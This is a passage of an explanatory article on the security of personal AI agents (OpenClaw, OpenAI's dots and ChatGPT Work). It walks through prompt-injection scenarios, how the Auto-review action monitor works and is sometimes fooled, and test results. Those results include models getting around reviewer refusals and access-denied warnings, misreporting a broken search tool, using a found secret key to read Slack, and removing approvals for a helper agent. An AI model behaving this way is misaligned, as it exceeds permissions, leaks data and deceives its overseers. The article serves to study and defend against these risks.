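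Steinberger's sharpest complaint is about *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found what he calls "ugly failures". He objects that they turned off safeguards, gave the agents broad control of the computer and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He has a point about the safeguards. However, according to OpenClaw's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default and commands run without approval in the standard setup. In those two respects, the study's agents were close to what ordinary users have.

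His main answer is that OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent". People who share an agent also share its access, so he advises companies to give separate agents to groups that don't trust each other. This deals with strangers who talk to the agent, but not with strangers whose emails it reads, so the parent in the school example is still exposed despite following his rule.

### Fixes and what they left unsolved

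OpenClaw was much safer by the fall than in January. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited it through an OpenAI program and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical. The project fixed every vulnerability that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account.

The auditors found that OpenClaw sometimes lost track of permissions when a request passed through several steps, or checked one action and then carried out another. They also warned that when a user withdraws access, an agent must lose it immediately, even in the middle of a long job. These problems could affect any agent that works for hours or hands tasks to other agents.

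The table also draws on OpenClaw's documentation, a TechSpot report on version 2.0, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register.

| Problem | Protection by fall 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted and recommends strong models | A good attacker can still mislead the model |
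| Malicious add-ons | Daily scans; users see where a plugin comes from before they install it | Scans can miss harmful instructions written in plain language |
| Open control panels | Local access by default; a command that checks for risky settings | Some packaged versions for servers are open to the network by default |
| Software flaws | Outside audit, less code in the core, and two people involved in releases | New flaws appear, and users have to install the fixes |
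| Passwords and keys | OpenClaw can keep them out of chats and the model's view; optional link to 1Password | The local store is unencrypted |
| Mistakes | One-time approvals expire if an automation's behavior changes | The sandbox is off by default, and commands run without approval |

Some of these protections work only if the user first removes old keys from unencrypted files. OpenClaw warns that the agent can read any key left in one. Users who aren't programmers probably wouldn't know where to look for these keys.

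OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) lists a high-severity flaw from late September, days after the audit summary. OpenClaw's Slack connection failed to check whether someone had permission. This may be one of the flaws the auditors found.

### What a successor has to handle

OpenAI can avoid some of these problems by running agents on its own servers, where it can install updates itself. But its agents also read strangers' emails and act in people's accounts. These questions can be put to ChatGPT Work and dots:

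- Can text from a stranger, in an email, web page or shared file, make the agent reveal private data or change something before the user agrees?
- What can the agent reach on the first day, and does it lose access at once when the user withdraws it, even in the middle of a job?
- Which actions need approval by default, and can the agent change that setting itself?
- Can anyone except the user give the agent orders or open its controls?
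- Who checks plugins and skills, and what happens to installed copies of one that turns out to be harmful?
- Can the model or a plugin read the user's passwords and keys?
- Can the user stop the agent from any device and undo what it did?
- Does OpenAI publish the flaws it fixes, and can outsiders test the agent for more?

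## Limits on what the agents can reach

By default, OpenClaw can use the whole computer it runs on, including any documents and passwords the owner keeps there. A new dot can use only its own cloud computer until the user adds apps, websites and devices, one at a time.

These limits remove some of OpenClaw's problems and leave others unchanged. Still others move to OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI, not the user, has to deal with them.

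### The dot's own computer

The cloud computer mainly protects the user's laptop. The password-stealing software in ClawHub's malicious skills worked because it ran on the machine where people kept their passwords. On a dot's computer, it would find the dot's working files but not the passwords saved in the user's browser. OpenAI can also update these machines. Users can open the dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*).

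This protection covers only files that stay on the laptop. If you upload a contract to your dot, or the dot downloads one from an email, the contract is on the cloud computer too.

Users manage dots through ChatGPT, so there is no control panel they could accidentally open to the internet. The risk is instead that someone else gets into the ChatGPT account, since anyone who signs in can give the dot orders and use the apps the account's owner has connected.

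OpenAI offers an optional setting called Advanced Account Security that makes that account harder to break into. Users sign in with a physical security key or a passkey, which is a login that is stored on a device and can't be typed into a fake website. OpenAI turns off passwords, sign-in codes sent by email or text, and account recovery by email. It gives users single-use recovery keys instead, which they should keep somewhere safe. Since September 25, users have also been able to check the time, location and device of recent sign-ins, according to OpenAI. Both features are worth using for anyone whose dot can read their email.

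OpenAI's servers are also a bigger target than any one laptop. An attacker who got past the barriers between dots could reach many people's work at once, and outsiders can't inspect those barriers the way they can inspect OpenClaw's code.

### Connected apps

Running an agent on a cloud computer doesn't protect a mailbox the user has connected. For example, the fake school newsletter tells an AI assistant to forward the family's tax return. The dot can't find the return if it's in a folder on the parent's laptop, but if an accountant once emailed it and the parent has connected Gmail, the dot can find it as easily as OpenClaw could.

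The choice of apps therefore matters more than where the agent runs. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says each dot works across the apps its user chooses to connect. Installing a plugin and authorizing an account are separate steps, so a user can install the Gmail plugin without granting access to a mailbox. Even an attacker who completely fools the model can't reach an account that the user never connected or signed in to.

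A connected mailbox can still hold far more than the agent needs for a job. The choir's treasurer might want help only with concert bookings, but a personal inbox also contains medical letters and password reset emails. The treasurer could set up a separate address for the choir and connect only that one.

Since September, OpenAI has also let users connect several accounts to a plugin and use work and personal accounts in the same conversation. This makes it easier to find a free evening, but it gives an attacker more to steal. For example, a malicious message in a personal inbox could lead the agent to a work file.

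According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, written for companies before dots came out, ChatGPT fetches the relevant passages when it uses an app and doesn't copy the whole source into long-term storage or a search index. This limits how much data someone could take by breaking into OpenAI's systems. It doesn't limit what the agent can find, because the agent can search the source again whenever it needs to.

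Dots remove one danger of OpenClaw's skills, since a bad plugin in the cloud can't search the user's laptop. But strangers can still plant instructions in any app that contains text from them.

### Signing in without showing the password

Many services have no plugin, so the agent has to use their websites. OpenClaw could read the keys and passwords stored on its owner's computer, and in one reported case it repeated a key in an answer. OpenAI tries to keep passwords away from the model.

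OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains how this works in ChatGPT Work. Suppose you ask it to compare electricity plans, and it needs to sign in to your supplier's website:

1. The agent asks for permission to open the site, unless you have already allowed it.
2. At the sign-in page, it stops. A second AI model checks the request, and the place where your password would go, for signs of a scam.
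3. You see the website's address and a preview of the sign-in form, and can inspect the live page.
4. You enter your username and password in a secure form, which sends them straight to the cloud browser. You may also have to enter a security code.
5. The agent continues on the signed-in website. The model never sees the username or password, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.

An attacker can't trick a model into revealing a password it has never seen, but this protection works only if people use the form. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the chat, where the model can read them.

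Users can change when ChatGPT needs permission to open a website. "Always ask" is the default, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT checks the address and asks only if the site seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets it open every site, and OpenAI advises against it. Users can also allow or block individual sites, such as their bank's, and these choices override the general setting.

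Dots can also sign in with saved passwords. The user checks the website's address and then approves the login, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password if the login comes from 1Password.

OpenAI has to store the passwords that users save in ChatGPT itself, so its assurance that ChatGPT doesn't store passwords can't apply to them. People who use a dot no longer have to worry about OpenClaw's unencrypted key file, but they now rely on OpenAI or 1Password to protect their passwords. Both companies can afford better security than most people have at home, though a break-in at either could affect many more people.

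### Sessions that stay open

Hiding the password doesn't stop the agent from using the account. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that proves they have signed in. The cloud browser keeps that cookie for later tasks, so the user doesn't have to sign in every time.

Notebookcheck, a technology site, objects that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second security step. Someone who stole it from OpenAI's servers could therefore get into the account.

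An open session also makes prompt injection more dangerous. Xcelcor notes that the user approves only the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Suppose your dot signs in to your insurer's website on Monday to look up the price of an X-ray, and on Thursday it reads a web page with hidden instructions to copy your medical claims. If the session is still open, the dot may not need to ask again before it opens your account. OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses against such instructions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

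Users can end these sessions by clearing the cookies in ChatGPT's settings, and the agent will then need a new sign-in. This makes sense after a one-off job with an insurer or a government office. It is less practical for a site that the dot checks every day, because the user would have to approve a sign-in every morning.

Clearing a cookie deletes the cloud browser's copy, but it may not help if someone has already stolen the cookie. A user who suspects theft can sign out on all devices through the website, if it offers that option.

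The cloud browser keeps its sessions separate from those on the user's computer, so it can't use the tabs, history, saved passwords or cookies in the user's ordinary browser. OpenClaw, by contrast, could run commands on the computer where these were stored.

### What OpenAI remembers, keeps and trains on

Ending a session doesn't delete what the agent has already read. If it found your X-ray prices, they may still be in the chat, and the dot may remember them.

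A dot begins with information from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI. It may therefore start with personal details that the user told ChatGPT for a different reason. It's a good idea to review saved memories before creating a dot. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says users can delete their memories, conversations and account data when they choose.

A temporary chat is safer for a sensitive question. By default, it doesn't use memory or plugins, creates no new memories and stays out of the chat history, so a dot shouldn't find it later. Locking a chat, an option OpenAI introduced in October, hides it from the normal history and search but doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether the company may train on it.

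Training depends on the type of account:

| Account | Use for training |
|---|---|
| Personal | The user decides in ChatGPT's data settings |
| Personal, with Advanced Account Security | OpenAI doesn't train on conversations while the setting is on |
| Enterprise | OpenAI doesn't train on data from connected apps by default |

The same data settings apply to what the agent reads on websites. Xcelcor recommends checking the training setting before approving a dot's first login, which is sensible because people who allowed training on their recipe questions may not want it on their insurance claims. In a company, the workspace's settings determine how long OpenAI keeps both chats and information that ChatGPT fetches from apps.

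The settings determine what OpenAI may do with information after a dot obtains it, but they don't limit what the dot can reach. Anyone with access to the disk could read OpenClaw's transcripts. A dot avoids this by storing its memory on OpenAI's servers, but the user then has to trust OpenAI to follow its own rules.

### Texting a dot

In October, Pro users in the US got a feature for texting with their dot through iMessage or RCS, the newer texting standard on Android phones. It is the closest OpenAI has come to how Steinberger first used OpenClaw, but the company limited it much more tightly. The dot and its user can text only each other, and OpenAI says neither the company nor the dot gets access to the user's other text conversations.

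By contrast, an OpenClaw agent with a connected chat app could message anyone, and a badly configured one might follow instructions from strangers. OpenAI's rule prevents both over text message. Someone who picks up your unlocked phone could still instruct the agent, because their texts would come from your number.

The messages go through Linq, an outside company whose service lets other companies send and receive texts and calls through their software. Linq receives the encrypted iMessages on the dot's behalf and passes them to OpenAI, so Linq can probably read them.

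The dot uses the same memory and plugins in texts as in the app, so if you ask by text what the hospital's latest email says, the answer passes through Linq even though you never connected Linq to your mailbox. The dot can also text first, so it could send private information through Linq without you asking. The ChatGPT app is safer for medical or financial matters.

A planted instruction can still reach the dot through email. If the dot follows the instruction, it might text its user a false warning with a link to a fake bank website. Users may be more likely to trust such a text because they know nobody else can write to them from that number.

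OpenAI says it has tested the partnership extensively for ways to break in, using its own most capable models and outside security firms. The testing is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't name the firms or include what they found, whereas the summary of OpenClaw's audit named Trail of Bits and gave the number of vulnerabilities. Linq advertises a SOC 2 Type II certification, which means an outside auditor checked whether its security controls worked over a period of time. The certification is useful evidence about Linq, but it doesn't test whether someone can trick a dot.

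### Features that reach the user's own machine

A dot can't read its user's other texts, but ChatGPT can if the user installs the Apple Messages plugin on a Mac. The plugin can search years of conversations, and the main protection is that ChatGPT reads them only when the user asks.

According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that works to protect journalists, OpenAI told TechCrunch that message content stays on the user's computer and isn't saved on the company's servers. Users can choose to save conversation data to the cloud. OpenAI's statement is about storage, but its models run on its servers, so a message probably has to be sent there before ChatGPT can summarize it.

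The strongest privacy complaint is still that the other people in a conversation have no say in whether ChatGPT can read it. Walsh, the expert who spoke to Fortune, said they would never find out that he had let a third party into the app. ChatGPT could therefore read a source's encrypted messages to a journalist, even if the source had been careful.

PhoneArena, a site about phones, makes a similar complaint about data on the user's disk. It criticizes OpenAI for a feature that logs keystrokes and saves them as unencrypted text, a description that fits Computer History. If the complaint is correct, malicious software on the Mac could read what the user typed, much as it could read OpenClaw's key file. Users who turn the feature on could reduce this risk by excluding the apps in which they type anything confidential.

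Browsers on the user's computer also differ in how much they expose to an agent. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own data and asks before it opens a new website. However, OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest Chrome instead, because an extension there can use websites where the user is already signed in. The user doesn't have to sign in again, but loses much of the separation that the cloud browser provides. An agent in the user's everyday browser could reach their bank or employer's website if they are already signed in there.

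These features bring back some of OpenClaw's usefulness and some of its risks. A user who wants the protection of a separate computer is better off turning them on only when a job needs them.

### Administrators' controls in companies

Companies can set limits that don't depend on each employee's judgment. OpenAI handles plugin availability, access to the app behind the plugin, role permissions, and account authorization separately. An administrator could, for example, let only the sales team use a customer database.

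OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, the index of its help pages, lists further controls for common office apps:

| App | What an administrator can limit |
|---|---|
| Google Drive | Access to shared drives and to employees' own files |
| Microsoft Teams | Which teams ChatGPT can access, and content with certain sensitivity labels |
| Outlook | Emails with certain sensitivity labels |
| SharePoint | Which sites ChatGPT can access, and supported files with certain labels |

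A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to an email or file. Excluding labeled emails works even if an attacker fools the agent, because ChatGPT can't fetch them. But it protects only what someone has labeled, so ChatGPT can still fetch a confidential paragraph that an employee pastes into an unlabeled email.

Employees' existing permissions also apply to their agents, according to OpenAI's release notes for Enterprise and Edu. An agent can't open a Google Drive file that its user can't open. This limits an agent less if its user is a senior employee, who may have access to almost everything.

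Someone could also avoid the company's rules by connecting a work account to their personal ChatGPT. An Enterprise organization can block this for supported apps when the work account uses its email domain. The block covers new connections, so administrators need to check for existing ones separately. On another page, administrators can see which outside applications can use employees' ChatGPT accounts or connected apps, and cut off any of them.

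Employers can limit specialist dots more tightly. Riley reports that each one gets its own identity and credentials for one defined job, such as processing invoices. It doesn't need access to an employee's whole mailbox, and the company can withdraw its access without locking anyone out. Most companies can't rely on this yet because OpenAI is starting with small pilots in which its engineers help define the dot's responsibilities.

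OpenAI doesn't offer dots to workspaces that require their data storage or AI processing to stay in the United Arab Emirates. Other rules about encryption or data location can affect eligibility.

### Why Europe had to wait

OpenAI excluded Pro users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK from the September launch without giving a reason in its release notes. Its current help page lists these regions as included, also without an explanation. It is unclear whether regulators played any part.

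The release notes listed only Pro accounts as excluded, not Business Premium. The reason may have been rules that protect consumers or their personal data, but OpenAI may also have wanted to save computing power, one of Altman's reasons for limiting the release in general. The nine-week delay is therefore poor evidence that dots were unsafe or unlawful in Europe, and their arrival in December doesn't show that a regulator approved them.

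## Limits on what the agents may do

Once a user connects a mailbox to an agent, the mailbox's safety depends largely on what the agent may do there without asking. OpenClaw's standard setup runs commands without approval. OpenAI sorts actions by risk, and its agents handle routine actions alone, ask before taking consequential ones and leave a few to the user.

OpenAI follows the same principle when its own staff use Codex. In its account of how it runs Codex safely, OpenAI writes that "low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless" and that riskier ones should stop for review.

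### What an agent may do without asking

The default setting for connected apps is "Allow low-risk actions". ChatGPT can do routine things in an app by itself, but has to ask before it does anything riskier. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says users can choose a default for their whole account before they connect an app. These settings can't override a company's policies or give ChatGPT more access than the app itself allows.

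Whether an action is low-risk depends on the circumstances. Adding a dentist's appointment to your own calendar harms nobody, but adding a meeting might send invitations to 40 people. How well the setting works therefore depends on how accurately each action's risk is judged.

For dots, the limits look like this. The last two rows come from OpenAI's help pages, as Xcelcor quotes them.

| Action | What the dot does |
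|---|---|
| Looking through connected apps for ways to help | Works alone, with tools that can only read |
| Opening a new website | Asks, unless the user has changed the default |
| Making a payment or booking | Asks first |
| Changing a password or transferring money | Hands over to the user, who has to do it |

Requiring a dot to hand a bank transfer over to the user is safer than letting it ask for approval, because a hurried user can't complete the transfer with one tap. But the limit depends on the type of action, and a thief can often get the same result another way. The same dot might only need approval to buy gift cards, and money spent on those is just as hard to recover.

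Purchases have become easier since dots came out. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) covered the purchasing feature Wallet in November. A careless approval can now cost money directly.

Users who run ChatGPT Work on their own computer can choose from three modes. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In this mode, ChatGPT can edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands, but it asks before it uses the internet or goes beyond the workspace. With "Auto-review", a second AI agent answers most of these requests for the user. "Full access" removes the limits on internet use and on going beyond the workspace. It is hard to switch to either of the last two modes by accident, because users have to turn the mode on in the settings before it appears in the menu, and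 then select it.

### Custom Rules

The choir's treasurer could use Custom Rules to let the dot answer members' questions about rehearsal times but require approval for any email that mentions money. The treasurer would then make this decision once instead of several times a week.

Users can easily make such a rule too broad. "You can email anyone I've written to before" covers more people than it seems to, probably including a former landlord and several online shops. Codex has a similar feature, in which users list commands that the agent may always run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so this rule permits almost everything. If people at an AI company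 write rules like this, other users will too.

A rule also needs something to enforce it. *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, cites a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent ignored 11 warnings in capital letters to leave a project alone. A model can misread a written rule or lose track of it during a long job, but software that blocks the action would still work. It isn't clear how much of Custom Rules OpenAI enforces with software and how much it leaves to the model, so it makes sense to test a new rule on something harmless first.

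### The separate check before a dot acts

OpenAI's safety post about dots also describes "a separate check before dots act", and its *Introducing dots* lists the review of actions alongside approvals. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often this check refuses an action or how often an attacker can fool it.

More is known about Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex in April. OpenAI says on its developer blog that Auto-review is one of the protections it uses to run persistent agents like OpenClaw internally. The check on dots may work similarly, but the details below are about Codex.

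1. Codex works in a sandbox, where it can take routine actions without review.
2. To do something outside the sandbox, it has to make a request. According to OpenAI's documentation, examples include editing a file elsewhere, opening a new website, or using an app function that requires approval.
3. A second Codex agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. At the launch, this reviewer ran on the model GPT-5.4.
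4. The reviewer approves the action or refuses it with a reason. After a refusal, Codex can look for a safer way or ask the user. The system stops the task if the refusals continue.

The reviewer is supposed to block actions that send private data to untrusted destinations, search for passwords or cookies, weaken security, or destroy something the user can't recover.

OpenAI uses a second agent to review actions because the agent doing the work is optimized to finish it and may treat a required approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a given action should go ahead.

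Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

They also tested the reviewer on dangerous actions, many of them in cases written for the test because real work contains so few:

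| Type of case | Share the reviewer refused |
|---|---|
| The agent goes too far by itself, for example by deleting something for good | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection that tries to run harmful code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All prompt injections, including those that delete or alter data | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version), in which refusing any action in a sequence counts | 96.1% |

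The reviewer caught data theft more reliably than it caught overeager agents, which it missed about one time in ten. Many of the prompt injections it allowed were minor, and the researchers often agreed with its decision. It seems to refuse harmless requests rarely, since it approved 99.1% of real requests.

These are good results, but a real attacker can keep changing an email until one version works. People and AI systems that attacked Auto-review for OpenAI found ways to get harmful commands approved. Trębacz and colleagues say they are fixing these cases but don't expect this type of system to provide guarantees. The reviewer also checks only the actions that reach it. If a plugin describes a function as harmless when it actually sends data, Codex might use the function without review.

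Auto-review's code is public, so outsiders can look for such gaps. They can't do the same for dots.

### How the safeguards have changed since 2025

In 2025, ChatGPT agent had some stricter limits than dots have now. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes them in detail.

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | On email and banking sites, it paused if the user became inactive or left the chat | Works while the user is away |
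| Memory | Off, so that attackers couldn't extract anything from it | On, and shared with ChatGPT |
| Payments | Asked first | Asks first |
| Bank transfers | Trained to refuse | Hands over to the user |

OpenAI had to give up the limits in the first two rows to build an always-on agent, because nobody can watch a dot all night and a dot without memory couldn't detect the wrong date on the choir's posters. Dots therefore depend more on the model's resistance to attacks, the separate check and the user's approvals.

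The 2025 document also reports how often the model resisted prompt injection in tests. The Operator column is for the version that ran on OpenAI's o3 model.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions in a text-only browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in a visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
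| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 75% |

In the last test, the one most like the fake school newsletter that asks for a tax return, ChatGPT agent failed a third of the time and did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI tested only the model. In the product, monitoring, filters and approvals could have stopped some of those attacks.

ChatGPT agent was more reliable at asking permission, which it did before 91% of the actions that required it. OpenAI believes the true rate is higher because the test was flawed. The agent asked every time before making financial transactions or changing who could open a file, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. In a separate test, it refused only 89% of requests for risky financial actions such as account transfers, while Operator refused 98%.

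These results are too old to show how well dots resist attacks, because dots use a much newer model. In July, OpenAI reported a perfect score from its own attack tests of ChatGPT Work, the closest result for a current product, but nobody outside the company had verified it. No comparable public figures are known for a complete dot with its apps, memory and checks. OpenAI published such figures in 2025 for a product with stricter limits, so it could publish them for dots too.

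### An example: a stranger asks for a contract

Suppose you run a small design studio, and your dot has access to your email and Google Drive. A stranger emails you, posing as the new lawyer for one of your clients, a hotel, and tells your dot to forward the signed contract before noon. This invented example shows what each protection should do.

The dot finds the email while looking for ways to help. At this point its tools can only read, so it can find the contract but can't send it.

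During planning, the dot should treat the email as information about what someone wants and tell you that a person at an unfamiliar address is asking for the contract. The attack should end here. If the model instead treats the request as part of its job, it prepares a reply with the contract attached.

A Custom Rule such as "Ask me before you send a file to someone new" should now prevent the dot from sending a signed contract to a stranger without asking you. Without such a rule, the default setting applies, and sending the contract shouldn't count as low-risk. But a rule such as "Send clients the documents they ask for" could help an attacker.

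If the separate check works like Auto-review, it should stop the dot from sending the contract, since the contract is private and you never asked the dot to send it. The check could still wrongly allow this if it is shown only the dot's attempt to send a contract to a client's lawyer, and not the stranger's email that prompted it.

**Approval.** If the check lets the action through, the dot should ask you to approve it. You would probably refuse if the request showed the full address and the attachment, but at the end of a long day you might accept one that said only "Reply to the hotel's lawyer?"

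If one protection fails, a later one can still protect the contract. ChatGPT agent failed to resist 33% of attacks in the hardest test, and Auto-review missed 0.7% of data thefts and similar attacks. If the two failures were unrelated, about 1 attack in 430 would get past both. This is a rough illustration rather than an estimate for dots, because the figures come from different products and tests. The real rate could also be higher, because the failures are probably related. A convincing email can fool both models, and a dot that mistakes the stranger for a lawyer will repeat that mistake in its request for your approval.

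If everything fails, you can pause the dot and open its activity list to see each step it took, but you can't take back the contract. The attack could also affect later jobs if the dot remembers the stranger's address as the lawyer's. According to Xcelcor, users currently can't view, edit or delete individual dot memories, though they can delete ChatGPT's. You could tell the dot that the address is fake, but you couldn't check whether it had removed the old entry.

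### Too many approvals and too few

Approval requests protect users only if users read them. Digital Applied cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a website's security certificate. It also cites a 2020 review that found people start to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it two or three times. A dot that asks ten questions a day would reach that point on the first morning. Browser warnings differ from approval requests, and some Chrome users may have known the site was safe, but the habit of clicking "yes" is probably similar.

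Frequent requests can also lead people to turn off protections. Trębacz and colleagues saw some Codex users switch to full access, some write rules that were far too broad, and others approve commands they didn't fully understand. In such cases, a system that asks less often can be safer than one that asks about everything.

People may make similar choices about sensitive data. OpenAI says that over 70% of people who use ChatGPT's Health feature let it use their connected data without asking each time. This suggests that most people would rather not be asked every time, even when the information is private. That may be sensible, since someone who asks about a blood test wants ChatGPT to read the result. But the figure only covers the use of data, and people may be more careful about letting an agent send or buy something.

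When too few actions need the user's approval, mistakes that only the user could have caught go through. A reviewer can detect that a dot is about to delete 300 emails but may miss that the user still needs one of them for a dispute with a landlord.

Digital Applied suggests letting a dot act without asking only when the user can undo the action. A dot could sort emails into folders and write drafts, but would have to ask before sending anything. This is a good rule for preventing mistakes, and users can add it to their Custom Rules. It works less well against theft. A dot can create a public link to a file and remove it a minute later, but someone may already have copied the file.

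The wording of a permission request matters as much as the number of requests. Steinberger's mother would learn little from a request to allow an action in Gmail, but "Send your tax return to someone you have never written to?" gives her what she needs to decide. OpenAI could test its wording by sending volunteers a few harmful requests among ordinary ones, and publish how many of the harmful ones they accept.

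### Incidents since launch

No stranger is publicly known to have taken over someone's dot or ChatGPT Work through a prompt injection. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the products are safe. Dots had been out for less than ten weeks by early December, and for most of that time only on the more expensive individual plans. Someone whose dot leaked a file might never find out. OpenClaw's problems became public quickly partly because anyone could read its code and search the internet for its control panels.

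The most serious known problem with approvals is still a defect in the Apple Messages plugin that can disable the approval prompt that should appear before ChatGPT sends a message. There are no known reports of anyone losing money or private data because of the defect, but it can occur without an attacker.

Reviewers of dots found smaller problems, such as the lost messages in Dan Shipper's test. If a request for approval gets lost, the dot should wait, which delays the reply. A late reply is better than an unwanted one, but users whose replies are repeatedly delayed may give the dot more authority.

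### Who is responsible when an agent is misled

OpenAI warns users about prompt injection and lets them choose how much authority to give. People might object that this makes users responsible for a danger they can't judge, and OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* shows why. The label marks certain features with risks that the industry hasn't yet fully solved, most often prompt injection. OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties and says people should turn them on only if they understand the risks and are comfortable with them. The page uses Codex's internet access as its example and doesn't mention dots.

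Few people can meet that condition, because understanding the risk requires knowing how often attacks succeed, and OpenAI can measure this much better than its customers can. Users who have never heard of prompt injection are the ones OpenAI most needs to protect, and they are also the least likely to learn much from a label.

The objection is even stronger for other people. A user can accept a risk to their own data by clicking "allow", but that doesn't mean their clients and friends accept it. In the contract example, the hotel never saw a warning or chose a setting, but its contract leaked. Someone whose private messages ChatGPT reads on a friend's Mac hasn't seen a warning or chosen a setting either.

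OpenAI replies that users should be able to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk, especially when their private data is involved. It says the labels add to existing protections and may disappear as safeguards improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection, including training, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, so OpenAI doesn't rely on warnings alone. If it removed every feature with some risk of prompt injection, it would have to remove email, which is one of the main reasons to have a personal agent.

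This is a reasonable answer for users who know what they are agreeing to, but only a partial one for everyone else. When the check stops a stranger from stealing a contract, it protects the hotel as well as the studio. But Auto-review can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. If the studio's owner told an agent with this kind of check to send the contract to a rival hotel, the check might allow it.

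OpenAI could take on more of the responsibility without removing any features. It could publish how often attacks on dots succeed and compensate people who lose money while using the default settings, much as banks often refund card fraud. Compensation would also help the hotel if it covered people who never had an account.

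## Whether the model does what the user means

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but an agent can stay within them and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the choir's treasurer tells a dot to "sort out the new date with the hall". The dot is allowed to email the hall's manager, and it accepts the first date offered, which is in the school holidays when half the choir is away.

| What goes wrong | Example | What could catch it |
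|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the goal | It accepts a date that doesn't suit the choir | A question to the treasurer before it replies |
| The agent oversteps the goal | It also cancels the piano tuner, whom nobody mentioned | An approval or a narrower rule |
| The agent reports work it hasn't done | It says it has told the printer, but it never sent the email | A look in the sent mail |
| A stranger misleads the agent | A fake email from the hall asks for the deposit again | Resistance to prompt injection, or an approval |

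The first three cases are failures of *alignment*, the match between what a model does and what people intend. Only the last involves an attacker. False reports are especially harmful in an always-on agent because users rely mainly on its reports to follow work they didn't watch.

### How GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests

Dots ran on the model GPT-6 Astra at their launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's safety tests, compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are for both models at their maximum reasoning effort, without the safeguards that surround them in a product:

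| What the model did wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Failed to admit that its search tool wasn't working | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |

The search test is the simplest check for false reports. The model got a task that normally requires a web search, but it had no working search tool. If it answered without saying so, a user could easily mistake a guess for a finding. GPT-6 Astra almost always mentioned that it had no working search tool.

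The model did worse with warnings, trying to get around them almost one time in five. Most of these cases had low stakes, but someone who locks a shared folder expects the model to stop when it gets an "access denied" message.

OpenAI also gave the models tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and browsing software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. The models did the tasks with and without a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

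| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a lot but GPT-6 Astra only a little, probably because a rule about when to ask works only if the model notices that it has something to ask about. Many of GPT-6 Astra's remaining mistakes may be ones it didn't recognize as risky. The cases were deliberately hard, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use.

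To get a more typical sample, OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra and Sol redo the last step of each with simulated tools. A monitoring system then flagged behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times, about once in 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times.

In one flagged case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret key in a service's settings and used the key to read Slack messages. Steinberger was delighted when his own agent did much the same in Morocco, but OpenAI counts this as a failure. GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer flags overall.

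In another case, the user wanted a helper that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. An agent that sets up other agents can therefore remove a protection its user was relying on, even when no attacker is involved.

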